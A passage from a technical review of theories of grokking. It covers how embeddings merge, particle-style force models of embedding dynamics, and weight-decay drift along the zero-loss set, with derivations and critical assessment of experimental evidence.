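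If two sequences lead to the same internal vector, the network treats every continuation of them alike. The extended model therefore has two freely moving vectors and $N$ linearised output maps, one for each continuation in the training data. The three equations keep their form, with averages over the continuations. The two vectors merge only if the targets agree for every continuation and

$$K<N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

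The constant $K$ is unknown and depends on the architecture. The shorter sequence has length $m$, and the shortest continuation has length $n$. At initialization, each step multiplies distances by $G$, which is below 1 when the weights are small. Merging therefore needs long sequences, plenty of data and small initial weights. Once enough vectors have merged, the network has only finitely many internal states and works for sequences of any length.

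Van Rossem and Saxe found 103,460 merged pairs, and all of them agreed on every future output. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory because it is close to a logical necessity. Merged vectors give identical outputs from then on, so a network that has fitted its training data cannot have merged a pair with different targets. The other predictions could more easily have failed. Mergers did begin only above a certain sequence length. When the researchers varied the amount of data and the starting weights, accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Many pairs that could have merged did not, perhaps because they never came close enough to interact.

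In real training, the networks first spread their internal vectors out, with a separate state for each sequence, and merged them only around the time the training loss reached zero. The basic model cannot reproduce this, because two points with the same targets can only approach each other. In an extended version, the points can drift away from where the output maps were linearised, which raises the number of variables to nine. If the two vectors have different effective learning rates, they now move apart before they merge. The recurrent networks did the same, more often for pairs with a larger difference between the rates. The extended model therefore produces a phase of memorising followed by one of merging, without any weight decay.

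The result does not carry over directly to the networks that first showed grokking. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction, they saw no clear merging in its hidden vectors. The attention matrix did show splitting followed by merging, but the theory does not explain how that would lead to a general rule.

Many points are easy to handle without a decoder. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) gives every sample and every class label its own vector and penalises the squared distance between each sample and its label. All the samples of a class then line up with their label. But different classes do not interact, so this version of the model leaves out the repulsion between points with different targets.

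*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses a different closure, variable projection, which keeps many samples and a decoder. The basic network has two linear layers, and the last is always at its optimum. The data fall into four classes, such as red and blue squares and circles, with any number of samples in each. The paper measures how well the direction from circle to square among red objects aligns with the corresponding direction among blue ones, using the cosine of the angle between them, $\alpha$, which is 1 if the network represents shape independently of colour.

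A symmetry assumption about the data makes this solvable. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the part of an arrangement that mixes shape with colour, divided by the strength of the part that encodes shape alone. Then $\alpha=(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$, and for the trained representation $\nu$ approaches $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, the geometric mean of its values for the inputs and the targets. If the inputs have $\alpha=0$ and the targets $\alpha=0.6$, then $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=0.25$, so the representation ends at $\alpha=0.33$. Similarly, in the pair model at small weights, $H_\infty$ is proportional to the geometric mean of the squared input and target distances. In Yang and colleagues' model, the final $\alpha$ does not depend on the size of the starting weights, but the largest $\alpha$ reached during training does.

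The analysis also extends to infinitely wide nonlinear networks. Networks with a smooth, S-shaped activation came close to the linear theory. In ReLU networks, $\alpha$ depended less on the targets and more on the inputs. For these networks, the activation function changes the arrangement that training produces, and a model in which the architecture enters only through two learning rates cannot reproduce this effect.

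## Embeddings simulated as particles with postulated or fitted forces

The equations of Baek and colleagues and of van Rossem and Saxe describe two points at a time, but an addition table involves every number at once. A particle simulation of training can follow many points together by treating each embedding as a particle. The researcher supplies a formula that gives the force on each particle from the positions of all the others, and this formula represents everything the decoder does. The program repeatedly moves every particle a small step along its force, and the researcher compares the result with the embeddings of trained networks. The force sets a particle's velocity, as the gradient does in gradient flow, rather than its acceleration, as in Newtonian mechanics.

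The parallelogram loss of Liu and colleagues gives a force law in which pairs with equal sums attract each other. Later work adds repulsion and either postulates the forces or fits them to training runs.

### A network with 34 embedding parameters

*Clustering and Alignment* (Musat, 2024) studies addition modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings, so a flat plot shows the whole embedding layer. The network adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through 32 ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero. A final linear layer then scores the 17 possible answers. The embeddings have 34 parameters and the later layers have 657. Musat trained the network with Adam on 80% of the 153 distinct pairs, running 100 random starts for 2,000 steps at each of four strengths of weight decay.

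The embeddings tended to form either grids or circles. In a grid, a step in a given direction always adds the same amount to the number. Suppose a step to the right adds 1 and a step up adds 4. Then 5 is at (1,1), 9 at (1,2), 6 at (2,1) and 8 at (0,2), so the embeddings of 5 and 9 sum to (2,3), as do those of 6 and 8. All pairs that sum to the same point have the same answer, so a grid helps the network generalise in the same way as parallelograms do. But the embeddings of 15 and 16, which also add up to 14 modulo 17, sum to (3,7). The decoder therefore has to learn several separate regions for each answer.

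Musat classed an arrangement as a circle if the embedding farthest from the origin was less than 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. In the other arrangements, a pair counts as a "grid imperfection" if the pair with the closest vector sum has a different answer. Assigning the answers to the sums at random would produce about 145 imperfections among the 153 pairs. The table gives the results for the networks and for the simulations described below.

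| System | Setting | Circles out of 100 | Average imperfections in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Weight decay 0 | 0 | 102.2 |
| Trained networks | Weight decay 0.3 | 1 | 72.7 |
| Trained networks | Weight decay 0.6 | 12 | 39.6 |
| Trained networks | Weight decay 1.0 | 18 | 31.6 |
| Simulation | Alignment strength 0.5 | 0 | 35.5 |
| Simulation | Alignment strength 1 | 17 | 36.3 |
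| Simulation | Alignment strength 2 | 56 | 42.9 |

Stronger weight decay gave more circles and cleaner grids. Networks with circles also did better on held-out pairs. At the strongest weight decay, their accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 46.7% for networks without them. Both figures are far below the near-perfect accuracy of larger networks that grok. Between weight decay 0.6 and 1.0, circles became more common, but the average accuracy of all 100 networks fell from about 53% to 49%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the structures form than about complete generalisation.

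### Clustering and alignment

The decoder receives only the sum of two embeddings, so Musat's forces act between sums. Write $\mathbf{x}_{ij}=\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j$ for one pair, $\mathbf{x}_{kl}$ for another, and $\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{x}_{ij}-\mathbf{x}_{kl}$ for the difference between them. The clustering force on $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ is

$$g_r\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2}\ \text{ if the answers differ},\qquad -g_a\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|}\ \text{ if they are equal}.$$

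Two sums with different answers need a decision boundary between them. The closer they are, the narrower the boundary and the steeper the gradient, so Musat makes the repulsion inversely proportional to distance. Two sums with the same answer probably lie in the same region of the classifier, and each moves towards the point where the classifier is most accurate. On average this point is the centre of the region, and Musat represents the movement as a pull of constant strength towards the other sum. The linearised decoder of Baek and colleagues instead gives a pull proportional to distance.

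Clustering does not account for circles, where sums with equal answers lie along a line through the centre, some of them on opposite sides. Musat attributes circles to an additional alignment force, which comes from the ReLU units. Weight decay keeps their biases small, so each unit switches on close to the origin, and the main freedom left to it is the direction in which its output grows. A unit is most useful to the classifier if this direction points at one of the sums. Such a unit has a constant slope on its own side of the origin and no slope on the other. Musat therefore adds a force on $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ of

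$$\pm f_a\,\frac{\mathbf{x}_{kl}}{|\mathbf{x}_{kl}|}\quad\text{if } \mathbf{x}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{kl}>0,$$

with a plus sign for equal answers and a minus sign for different ones. If the two sums point in directions $\phi$ apart and have equal answers, this force pushes $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ outwards with strength $f_a\cos\phi$ and turns it towards the other sum with strength $f_a\sin\phi$.

In this account, weight decay on the decoder changes the forces on the embeddings. Without it, decision boundaries could become extremely narrow. The force on a sum would then be strong close to a boundary and almost zero farther away, so the embeddings could get stuck. Musat's measurements support part of this explanation, since weight decay strongly limited the weights of the ReLU layer and limited its biases even more. The measurements do not show that the resulting forces follow the proposed formulas.

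*Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (2022) derives two forces of this kent from the loss, which act on the internal vectors of a deep network with weight decay. An attraction pulls the vectors towards the origin, especially along directions in which the previous layer's vectors are small. A repulsion pushes them outwards, especially along directions in which the next layer's vectors are large. These forces depend on the layers on both sides, whereas Musat's formulas use only the positions of the embeddings.

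### What the simulations reproduce

The simulation starts 17 particles at random positions in the plane and applies the combined forces with $g_r=g_a=1$. In the full table, combinations of sums with different answers outnumber those with equal answers by 18 to 1. Musat weights the forces so that the two groups contribute equally. After each step, the program shifts and rescales the particles to keep their mean at zero and their variance constant. Each run takes 100 steps without momentum, so the simulation cannot be used to test how long a network takes to form its structures.

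The particles formed the same kinds of grids and circles as the embeddings. At an alignment strength of $f_a=1$, they formed 17 circles in 100 runs, close to the 18 circles among the 100 networks with the strongest weight decay. But with samples of this size, a difference of about ten could be due to chance, so the 12 circles at weight decay 0.6 are also compatible with the simulation. No calculation links a weight decay of 1.0 to an alignment strength of 1. The number of circles rises from 0 to 56 as $f_a$ increases from 0.5 to 2, so some value in between would probably have matched any of the networks' counts.

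The qualitative prediction that a stronger alignment force produces more circles carries more weight. But $f_a$ does not fully substitute for weight decay. Networks without weight decay formed no circles and had 102 imperfections on average, while the simulation without circles had only about 36. Musat's explanation allows for this difference, because weight decay should also strengthen clustering, but the simulations varied only alignment.

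The final shape the particles form is weak evidence for any particular force law. Suppose that all pairs take part and that the force law treats all directions alike and depends only on positions and on which answers are equal. A perfect circle is then at rest under any such law. Rotating the circle by one place turns each number $k$ into $k+1$ and leaves equal answers equal, so the force on each particle is the same relative to its position. Mirror symmetry makes this force point towards or away from the centre, and the rescaling cancels it. The force law determines only whether the circle is stable and how often random starts reach it.

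Rings also form in systems unrelated to arithmetic. In an example from *Data-driven Learning of Interaction Laws in Multispecies Particle Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2025), particles of two species repel one another at short distances and attract at long ones, and settle into a ring with the species scattered around it. For embeddings, the order of the numbers around the ring is therefore more informative than the ring. Musat's criterion for a circle does not check this order, though he reports that it detected circles accurately in these networks.

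A two-dimensional embedding space has room for only one full circle, while larger networks use several. Musat also trained networks with three- and four-dimensional embeddings, whose two-dimensional projections still showed grids and circles. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) study competition between whole representations rather than single embeddings. They suggest that a network learning modular addition starts with many possible solutions, which compete for limited resources like species in an ecosystem.

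### A potential learned by a second network

A researcher can also fit the force to the observed motion instead of postulating a formula. In *Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles*, Mehta, Liu and Tegmark (2024) did this for networks that learn addition. Like Baek and colleagues, they call the particles "repons". They assumed that the force is conservative, meaning it points down the slope of some potential energy, and trained a second neural network to represent that energy. They found that such a force described how the embeddings moved and had an attractive and a repulsive part. They call these results preliminary.

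Near its minimum, the attractive potential is quadratic, which agrees with the spring-like attraction from a linearised decoder. The repulsive potential resembles the Higgs potential of particle physics, whose basic form is $-\alpha r^2+\beta r^4$ with positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This form has a hump at $r=0$ and a minimum at the same distance in every direction. A particle at the top has no preferred direction but must roll down in a particular one, which physicists call symmetry breaking.

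The fitted and postulated laws differ in form. In Musat's law, the attraction is constant and the repulsion grows without limit as two sums approach each other. The other law has a Higgs-like repulsion that vanishes at zero distance and a quadratic attraction that weakens as the particles get closer. Both laws could be right, since the networks and tasks differed, but the similar success of such different forces is a reason for caution about either.

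Musat's alignment force is also not conservative. Suppose two sums with the same answer start at the same point, at distance 1 from the origin. One moves out to distance 2, the other turns 60 degrees about the origin, the first moves back, and the second turns back. The alignment force does a total work of $f_a/2$ over this closed loop, whereas a conservative force would do none. Under gradient flow, a decoder that is frozen or at its best response always gives a conservative force, so neither can produce Musat's law exactly. Mehta and colleagues' result is compatible with a decoder that stays near its best response, but it does not show that the decoder does so.

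Inferring physical forces from motion raises related problems. *Learning Physics-Consistent Particle Interactions* (2022) shows that unconstrained graph neural networks can infer forces that violate the law of action and reaction, and so cannot be the real ones. Requiring forces to be conservative is another useful constraint, but for embeddings it is an assumption about the decoder rather than a law of nature. In the example with two species, the learned forces were very accurate at the distances that occurred in the data, but this does not guarantee accuracy at other distances.

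### Does the decoder have a memory?

A force that depends only on positions must be the same whenever the embeddings are in the same place, but the real gradient also depends on the decoder's weights and so on the history of training. The pair equations of Baek and colleagues, with the half-separation $c$ and the decoder's stretch $a_2$, show how much this can matter. Solving their conserved quantity $C$ for $a_2^2$ and substituting it into the equation for $c$ gives

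$$\frac{dc}{dt}=-2\eta_A\left(\eta_x C\,c+c^3\right)=-\frac{dU}{dc},\qquad U(c)=\eta_A\eta_x C\,c^2+\tfrac12\eta_A c^4.$$

Within one run, a force that depends only on position therefore describes the motion exactly, and this force has a potential. But $C$ contains the decoder's starting value, so another run can have a different potential. In the earlier example, both learning rates and both starting values are 1, so $C=-\tfrac12$, and the half-separation shrinks at a rate of 0.22 when $c=0.8$. If $a_2$ starts at 2 instead, then $C=1$ and the rate at the same position is 2.62, almost twelve times as high.

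For negative $C$, $U$ has the same form as the Higgs potential. Its minimum is at $c=0.71$, where the first run stops. At shorter distances the formula would push the points apart, but the actual decoder never repels them, and the run never reaches those distances. A smooth potential fitted to this run could therefore show a nonexistent short-range repulsion. It is unknown whether anything similar contributed to the shape found by Mehta and colleagues.

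Timescale separation can erase part of the memory if the decoder has a single best response, and weight decay also helps. With Musat's learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 1.0, decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of $e$ in about 100 of the 2,000 steps. A law based on positions alone is therefore more plausible for those networks than for the ones without weight decay, although the decoder may still lag behind the embeddings. Adam also adds its own memory because each step uses running averages of past gradients.

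### Comparing the forces with measured gradients

Researchers can check a force inferred from simulated particles against the one they put into the simulation. *Inferring interaction potentials from stochastic particle trajectories* (2024) does this for a potential that a neural network learned from Brownian motion. Embeddings have no known potential, but researchers can calculate the exact gradient of the loss for each embedding at any training step. In Musat's network this gradient has only 34 components.

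A direct test would save the embeddings at many points in training, calculate the forces the formula predicts, and compare their directions and relative sizes with those of the gradients. Any constants should come from other runs. Since the simulation recentres and rescales its particles, the comparison should ignore uniform shifts and overall stretching, and it should treat Adam's steps separately from the gradients. Musat's paper does not make this comparison, and it acknowledges that the origin of clustering and alignment needs further work.

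To measure the decoder's memory, an experimenter could hold one set of embeddings fixed, train several decoders on it from different starting weights, and compare the gradients they produce. If the gradients differ widely, no force law based only on the embeddings' positions can be accurate for all the decoders.

Measuring the forces between individual sums requires another experiment, because one training example affects another's sum only through the decoder and any embeddings they share. An experimenter could fix the embeddings, remove the pair $(k,l)$ from the training set, let the decoder adjust, and measure how the gradient at $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ changes. Repeating this for many pairs would show how the force depends on distance, including whether the attraction is constant, as Musat assumed, or grows like that of a spring.

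## The first layer after memorisation, with the output layer always optimal

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat assumes that the output layer of a two-layer network is always optimal for the current embeddings. This assumption determines how the output layer responds to the embeddings, so the force on them can be derived by differentiating the loss instead of guessed. The result applies after memorisation, when the network already fits its training examples and only a very small weight decay still moves the weights systematically.

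### Learning addition from one example

Musat's simplest model has two weights and computes $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. It trains on one example, $1+1=2$, starting from $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=2$ fits this example, so the zero-loss set is a line. Only the point $(1,1)$ on this line gives the correct sum for all inputs.

Under gradient flow, the sum $s=w_1+w_2$ and the difference $d=w_2-w_1$ evolve separately:

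$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-4(s-2)-2\lambda s,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=-2\lambda d.$$

The example determines the sum of the two weights, which comes within 5% of its final value in a time of about 0.75, whatever the weight decay. The weights are then close to $(0,2)$. The example doesn't affect the difference between them, so only weight decay shrinks it. With $\lambda=0.01$, shrinking it to 5% takes a time of 150, and both weights end at 0.995. With $\lambda=0.2$, it takes only 7.5, but the weights end at 0.909, farther from the line. Musat's runs show the same trade-off, with smaller weight decay giving a better fit but later generalisation. The training loss became very low after about 10 steps and the test loss after a few hundred.

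The model generalises because the solution with the smallest weights happens to be the correct one. If the true rule were $y=2x_2$, the same example would still fit it, but the memorising solution $(0,2)$ would be correct and weight decay would slowly move the weights away from it.

On a line, only one direction reduces the norm of the weights. Musat therefore adds a third weight and trains on $1+1+1=3$, which turns the zero-loss set into a plane. From four different starts, the weights first reached the plane and then moved straight towards $(1,1,1)$. This is the direction that reduces the norm fastest while keeping the loss at zero.

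### Drift along the zero-loss set

In a nonlinear network, the zero-loss set is usually curved. At a typical point on it, the directions in which the weights can move without changing any training output form a flat space, the tangent space. If the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of all training outputs with respect to all weights, these are the directions $v$ with $Jv=0$. Musat argues that after memorisation the weights follow

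$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}\approx-2\lambda\,(I-J^{+}J)\,\theta,$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $J$. The matrix in brackets keeps only the part of the shrinkage that lies in the tangent space.

The proof assumes gradient flow on squared error, a smooth network with at least as many parameters as training outputs, and a trajectory that avoids singular points, where $J$ loses rank. It has two parts. Suppose training starts on the zero-loss set. Gradient flow never increases the total loss, so

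$$L(\theta(t))\le L_\lambda(\theta(t))\le L_\lambda(\theta(0))=\lambda\|\theta(0)\|^2.$$

Weak enough weight decay therefore keeps the network as close to the set as we like, for all time. The other part concerns the direction of the loss gradient near the set. For every tangent direction $v$ at the nearest zero-loss point,

$$\left|\cos\angle\bigl(v,\nabla L(\theta)\bigr)\right|<C\,\mathrm{dist}(\theta),$$

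where $\mathrm{dist}(\theta)$ is the distance to the set. Close to the set, the loss gradient thus points almost straight back to it and leaves motion along it to weight decay.

These two bounds do not quite complete the argument, because the bound on the loss allows the weights to be a distance of order $\sqrt\lambda$ from the set. At that distance, the loss gradient could still push them along the set with a strength of order $\lambda$, the same order as weight decay. A standard estimate shows that the distance is actually of order $\lambda$, because the loss pulls the weights back at a rate that does not depend on $\lambda$. The loss gradient's push along the set is therefore only of order $\lambda^2$.

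Norm minimisation can lead directly to a singular point, although Musat is not concerned about such points because they form a set of measure zero, which a random trajectory would almost surely miss. For example, if a network computes $w_1w_2x$ and has target 0, the zero-loss set consists of the two axes, which cross at a singular point at the origin. Weight decay moves the weights along an axis towards the origin wherever they start.

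To test the predicted direction, Musat trained five two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 11, with 128 hidden units and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, and held out 7 of the distinct pairs for testing. At each point he took the change in the weights over the last 10 steps, which averages out fast oscillations. He then found a nearby zero-loss point by running 100 steps without weight decay, and projected $-\theta$ onto the tangent space there. He presents the cosine similarity between the weight change and this projection as support for the theory. The networks have 2,816 weights, so random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.02, and a high similarity would not arise by chance. However, plain shrinkage towards zero also has a positive cosine with the predicted direction, so a stricter test would compare the network's motion with both.

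### A proof that includes memorisation

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, independently proved a similar result that covers both memorisation and the slow drift. Their loss $F$ can be any sufficiently regular function, and training follows $dw/dt=-\nabla F(w)-\lambda w$ from any starting point. They assume that training without weight decay stays bounded and ends on a smooth manifold of minima. They also assume that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction perpendicular to the manifold.

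As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the path over any fixed period approaches the path without weight decay, so weight decay has almost no effect on memorisation. To study what happens after memorisation, Boursier and colleagues speed up time by a factor of $1/\lambda$. The sped-up path converges to the flow that starts at the memorising solution and reduces $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ as fast as possible within the manifold.

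The main idea of the proof is to follow $\Phi(w)$, the point at which training without weight decay would end if it started from $w$. Moving down the loss gradient doesn't change this endpoint, so only weight decay can:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Phi(w)=-\lambda\,D\Phi_w\,w.$$

On the manifold, the derivative $D\Phi_w$ is the projection onto the tangent space, so the equation becomes Musat's drift, up to a factor of 2 that comes from writing the penalty as $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ instead of $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$.

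In one experiment, the task was to recover a $20\times20$ matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries. The training loss fell almost at once, at time 1, but the solution had many large singular values. From about time 100, all but three of these began to decay, and by about time 10,000 the network had recovered the true matrix. Singular points are a difficulty here too, because the minima form a manifold only once degenerate points are excluded, and the drift favours low-rank solutions, which lie near such points. Boursier and colleagues leave this problem open.

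They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on 10 points from a curve made of three ReLUs. The network fitted the points by time 1, and by about time 100,000 its curve was much smoother and more accurate. The theorem does not cover this network, because ReLU isn't smooth, but training appeared to go through the same two phases.

Their theorem covers optimisation but not test error. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, show that generalisation can depend heavily on which norm training minimises. For a sparse linear rule with far more features than samples, they construct a family of norms whose minimisers all fit the data exactly. As one constant in the norm crosses a threshold, the minimiser changes from the exact rule to one that does no better than always predicting zero. In a network, a small weight norm corresponds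 to simplicity of the computed function under some other measure, and that measure has to suit the task for the network to generalise.

### Deriving the first-layer equation

Musat's network for modular addition has a first layer $W_1$ and an output layer $W_2$. Each row of the input matrix $X$ has a 1 for each of the two numbers in a training pair (or a 2 if they are equal), so the rows of $W_1$ are the embeddings, and $XW_1$ contains their sums. The hidden activations are $H=\sigma(XW_1)$, with one row per training pair, and the loss is

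$$L_\lambda=\|HW_2-Y\|^2+\lambda\bigl(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\bigr),$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

For a fixed $W_1$, the best output layer is the ridge-regression solution given earlier. An algebraic identity turns it into

$$\phi(W_1)=H^{\top}(HH^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}Y.$$

This form is more convenient because each entry of $HH^{\top}$ compares two training pairs. The matrix is invertible if the hidden vectors of the pairs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many hidden units as pairs. Musat states the condition as full column rank of $H$, but the formula needs full row rank. We can drop $\lambda$ from the bracket when it is much smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of $HH^{\top}$. With $A=(HH^{\top})^{-1}$, the best output layer is then $H^{\top}AY$, the smallest one that fits the training data exactly.

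The squared error of this solution is of order $\lambda^2$, so the penalty on the weights dominates the reduced cost. The squared size of the output layer simplifies because $A$ cancels one factor of $HH^{\top}$:

$$\|H^{\top}AY\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}(Y^{\top}AHH^{\top}AY)=\mathrm{Tr}(Y^{\top}AY).$$

This gives

$$R(W_1)=\lambda\|W_1\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(Y^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}Y\bigr).$$

To differentiate the trace, we use the rule $d(P^{-1})=-P^{-1}(dP)P^{-1}$ with $P=HH^{\top}$. Its derivative with respect to $H$ is $-2AYY^{\top}AH$. The chain rule then passes this through the activation function and the input matrix:

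$$\nabla R=2\lambda W_1-2\lambda X^{\top}\bigl[(AYY^{\top}AH)\odot\sigma'(XW_1)\bigr],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The final line of Musat's appendix has both signs reversed, but the equation in his main text is correct. Gradient flow follows $-\nabla R$. Measuring time in units of $1/(2\lambda)$, so that $\tau=2\lambda t$, removes the weight decay from the equation:

$$\frac{dW_1}{d\tau}=X^{\top}\bigl[(AYY^{\top}AH)\odot\sigma'(XW_1)\bigr]-W_1.$$

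In this limit, weight decay determines how fast the embeddings move but not their path. The number of training steps needed to reach any point on the path is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. Pracher and colleagues found the same scaling in their sweeps.

### What the two forces do

The term $-W_1$ pulls every embedding towards zero, and the other term is ordinary backpropagated error. With the output layer at its optimum, a small error $Y-HW_2\approx\lambda AY$ remains because weight decay prevents an exact fit. Multiplying this error by the output weights gives the force on the hidden vectors. The factor $\sigma'$ restricts this force to the hidden units that are active for a given pair, and $X^{\top}$ sums it over all training pairs that contain a given number.

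The force lowers $\mathrm{Tr}(Y^{\top}AY)$, the squared size of the output layer that the current embeddings require. An example with two training pairs, worked out here for illustration, shows which arrangements need little output weight. Suppose their hidden vectors $\mathbf h_1$ and $\mathbf h_2$ both have squared length $q$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. The squared size of the output layer is $2/(q(1+c))$ if the two pairs have the same answer and $2/(q(1-c^2))$ if their answers differ.

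| Cosine between the hidden vectors | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2/q$ | $2/q$ |
| 0.5 | $1.33/q$ | $2.67/q$ |
| 0.9 | $1.05/q$ | $10.5/q$ |

Pairs with the same answer save output weight by pointing the same way. Pairs with different answers do best at right angles, and the cost grows without limit as they align. Before it passes through the activation function, the force on $\mathbf h_1$ is

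$$\frac{\mathbf h_1+\mathbf h_2}{q^2(1+c)^2}\ \text{ for equal answers},\qquad \frac{(1+c^2)\,\mathbf h_1-2c\,\mathbf h_2}{q^2(1-c^2)^2}\ \text{ for different ones}.$$

Both forces also push $\mathbf h_1$ outwards, since longer hidden vectors allow smaller output weights, and the shrinkage of $W_1$ opposes this.

For the particle simulations, Musat postulated an attraction between equal answers and a repulsion between different ones. Here both follow from the loss, but they depend on angles between hidden vectors instead of distances between sums of embeddings. Two perpendicular vectors with different answers don't affect each other's direction. With more than two training pairs, the inverse matrix $A$ also mixes all of them, so a third pair can change the force between the first two. A sum of fixed forces, each between two training pairs, therefore can't reproduce the dynamics exactly.

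### Simulating the embeddings alone

Musat simulated the equation for addition modulo 37, with 512 ReLU units and a random 70% of the 703 distinct pairs for training. The program updates only the embeddings, calculating their velocity from the equation and taking steps of size 0.001 in the rescaled time. To measure test accuracy, it computes the output layer from the formula.

In five runs from different random starts, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. The training loss was zero throughout, because the formula for the output layer guarantees an exact fit. The delay therefore comes entirely from the slow movement of the embeddings. The model has no decoder weights of its own, yet it shows a delay that the theories of Liu and colleagues and of Baek and colleagues could not predict.

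For one of the runs, Musat split the embeddings into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for their transformer. For each frequency $k$ he computed

$$F_k=\frac1p\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi ijk/p}\,\mathbf E_j,$$

whose real and imaginary parts span the plane in which the numbers could form a circle of that frequency. By the end, the two parts had become equally long and perpendicular, as they must be for a true circle and not an ellipse. Different frequencies also relied on different groups of hidden units. The effective loss of Liu and colleagues gave the same value to a circle, a line and a random cloud on the full addition table. Musat's equation produces circles without any built-in preference for them.

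He does not plot the simulated path against an ordinary training run, so the agreement with real networks is qualitative. The equation would allow a quantitative comparison, because one simulated step corresponds to $0.001/(2\eta\lambda)$ ordinary steps at learning rate $\eta$. A real network of this kind should therefore stay at chance for about $0.25/(\eta\lambda)$ steps and generalise perfectly by about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, these are 2,500 and 10,000 steps. The real run would have to start from the same embeddings, and its timing might still differ, as the next part explains.

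The simulation is also close to the limit of where the formula applies, with 492 training pairs and 512 hidden units. Even if the entries of $H$ were independent Gaussians, the largest eigenvalue of $HH^{\top}$ would be about 10,000 times the smallest, and dropping $\lambda$ is safe only if it is small compared with the smallest. For addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 6,441 distinct pairs used for training, the formula would require more than 1,900 hidden units.

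### How fast the output layer adapts

The equation combines two approximations, and small weight decay justifies only one of them. It keeps the network near the zero-loss set, but it does not make the output layer fast. Once the network fits its training data, we can write the output layer as

$$W_2=H^{\top}AY+N,\qquad HN=0.$$

The matrix $N$ changes no training output, so the data leave it free. It can change the outputs for new pairs, however, and after memorisation it may still contain much of the random starting weights. In the best response, $N$ is zero. In real training with the embeddings held still, only weight decay acts on it:

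$$\frac{dN}{dt}=-2\lambda N.$$

By the time $N$ has shrunk by a factor of $e$, the embeddings have moved a substantial distance, however weak the weight decay.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analysed this slow shrinkage exactly for models that are linear in their parameters, as the output layer is when the embeddings are fixed. With momentum $\beta$ and a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, free directions take about

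$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\text{starting size}}{\text{final size}}$$

steps to shrink to a given size. Under mild conditions on the learning rate, every direction that affects a training output settles faster. Kim also separates free directions that affect predictions on new inputs from those that affect no prediction at all, and only the ones that affect new inputs delay generalisation. On modular addition, the measured delay was proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, with a fitted exponent of 1.01. But the theory holds the features fixed, and Kim notes that feature learning changed the results noticeably in this experiment.

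In Musat's simulation, the free part would be small, since only 20 of the 512 dimensions in each column of $W_2$ are free. The reduced equation can still be wrong there, because the force on the embeddings also depends on the remaining training error. Pracher and colleagues derived this error for networks in which multiplying all weights by a number $m$ multiplies the output by $m^D$. While the tangent kernel $K$ stays fixed, the error settles at $D\lambda(K+D\lambda I)^{-1}Y$, where $Y$ is written as one long vector. As a fraction of the target, the error is largest in directions that the current features represent weakly.

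For Musat's network, $D=2$, and the kernel is the sum of $HH^{\top}$, which comes from the output weights, and a part $K_1$ from the first-layer weights. A short calculation for slow drift along the zero-loss set, which neither paper contains, gives the same expression at small $\lambda$ even though the kernel changes. The errors in the full network and in the reduced model are then

$$2\lambda\,(K_1+HH^{\top})^{-1}Y\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,(HH^{\top})^{-1}Y.$$

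They agree if the two layers contribute equally to the response, which they do when training converges. If the output weights are large compared with the hidden activations, $K_1$ dominates, and the reduced model greatly overestimates the error. In the two-number example with $a=0.5$ and $b=2$, the formulas give $0.47\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, which match the shortfalls found earlier.

Measurements on trained networks also suggest that the output layer lags behind. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on addition modulo 31. At intervals, they used ridge regression to fit a separate output layer to the hidden activations on the training pairs, without putting it into the network. In every run, this refitted layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own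 output layer did. If the network's output layer had always been at its ridge optimum, both would have reached that accuracy at the same time.

These networks used cross-entropy and updates of fixed length, so their optimum differs from the ridge solution, and the evidence is indirect for Musat's setting. *Two Speeds of Learning* still supports the same conclusion. It compares the actual output layer with the best regularised one on modular addition, permutations and parity, and finds that the actual one favours the training data before the network generalises.

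### Cross-entropy and deeper networks

Musat notes that his results do not cover cross-entropy and that the closed-form equation applies only to two-layer networks. The theorem on drift along the zero-loss set allows more layers, but the ridge formula then gives only the optimal final layer, and the weights of all earlier layers remain in the equations.

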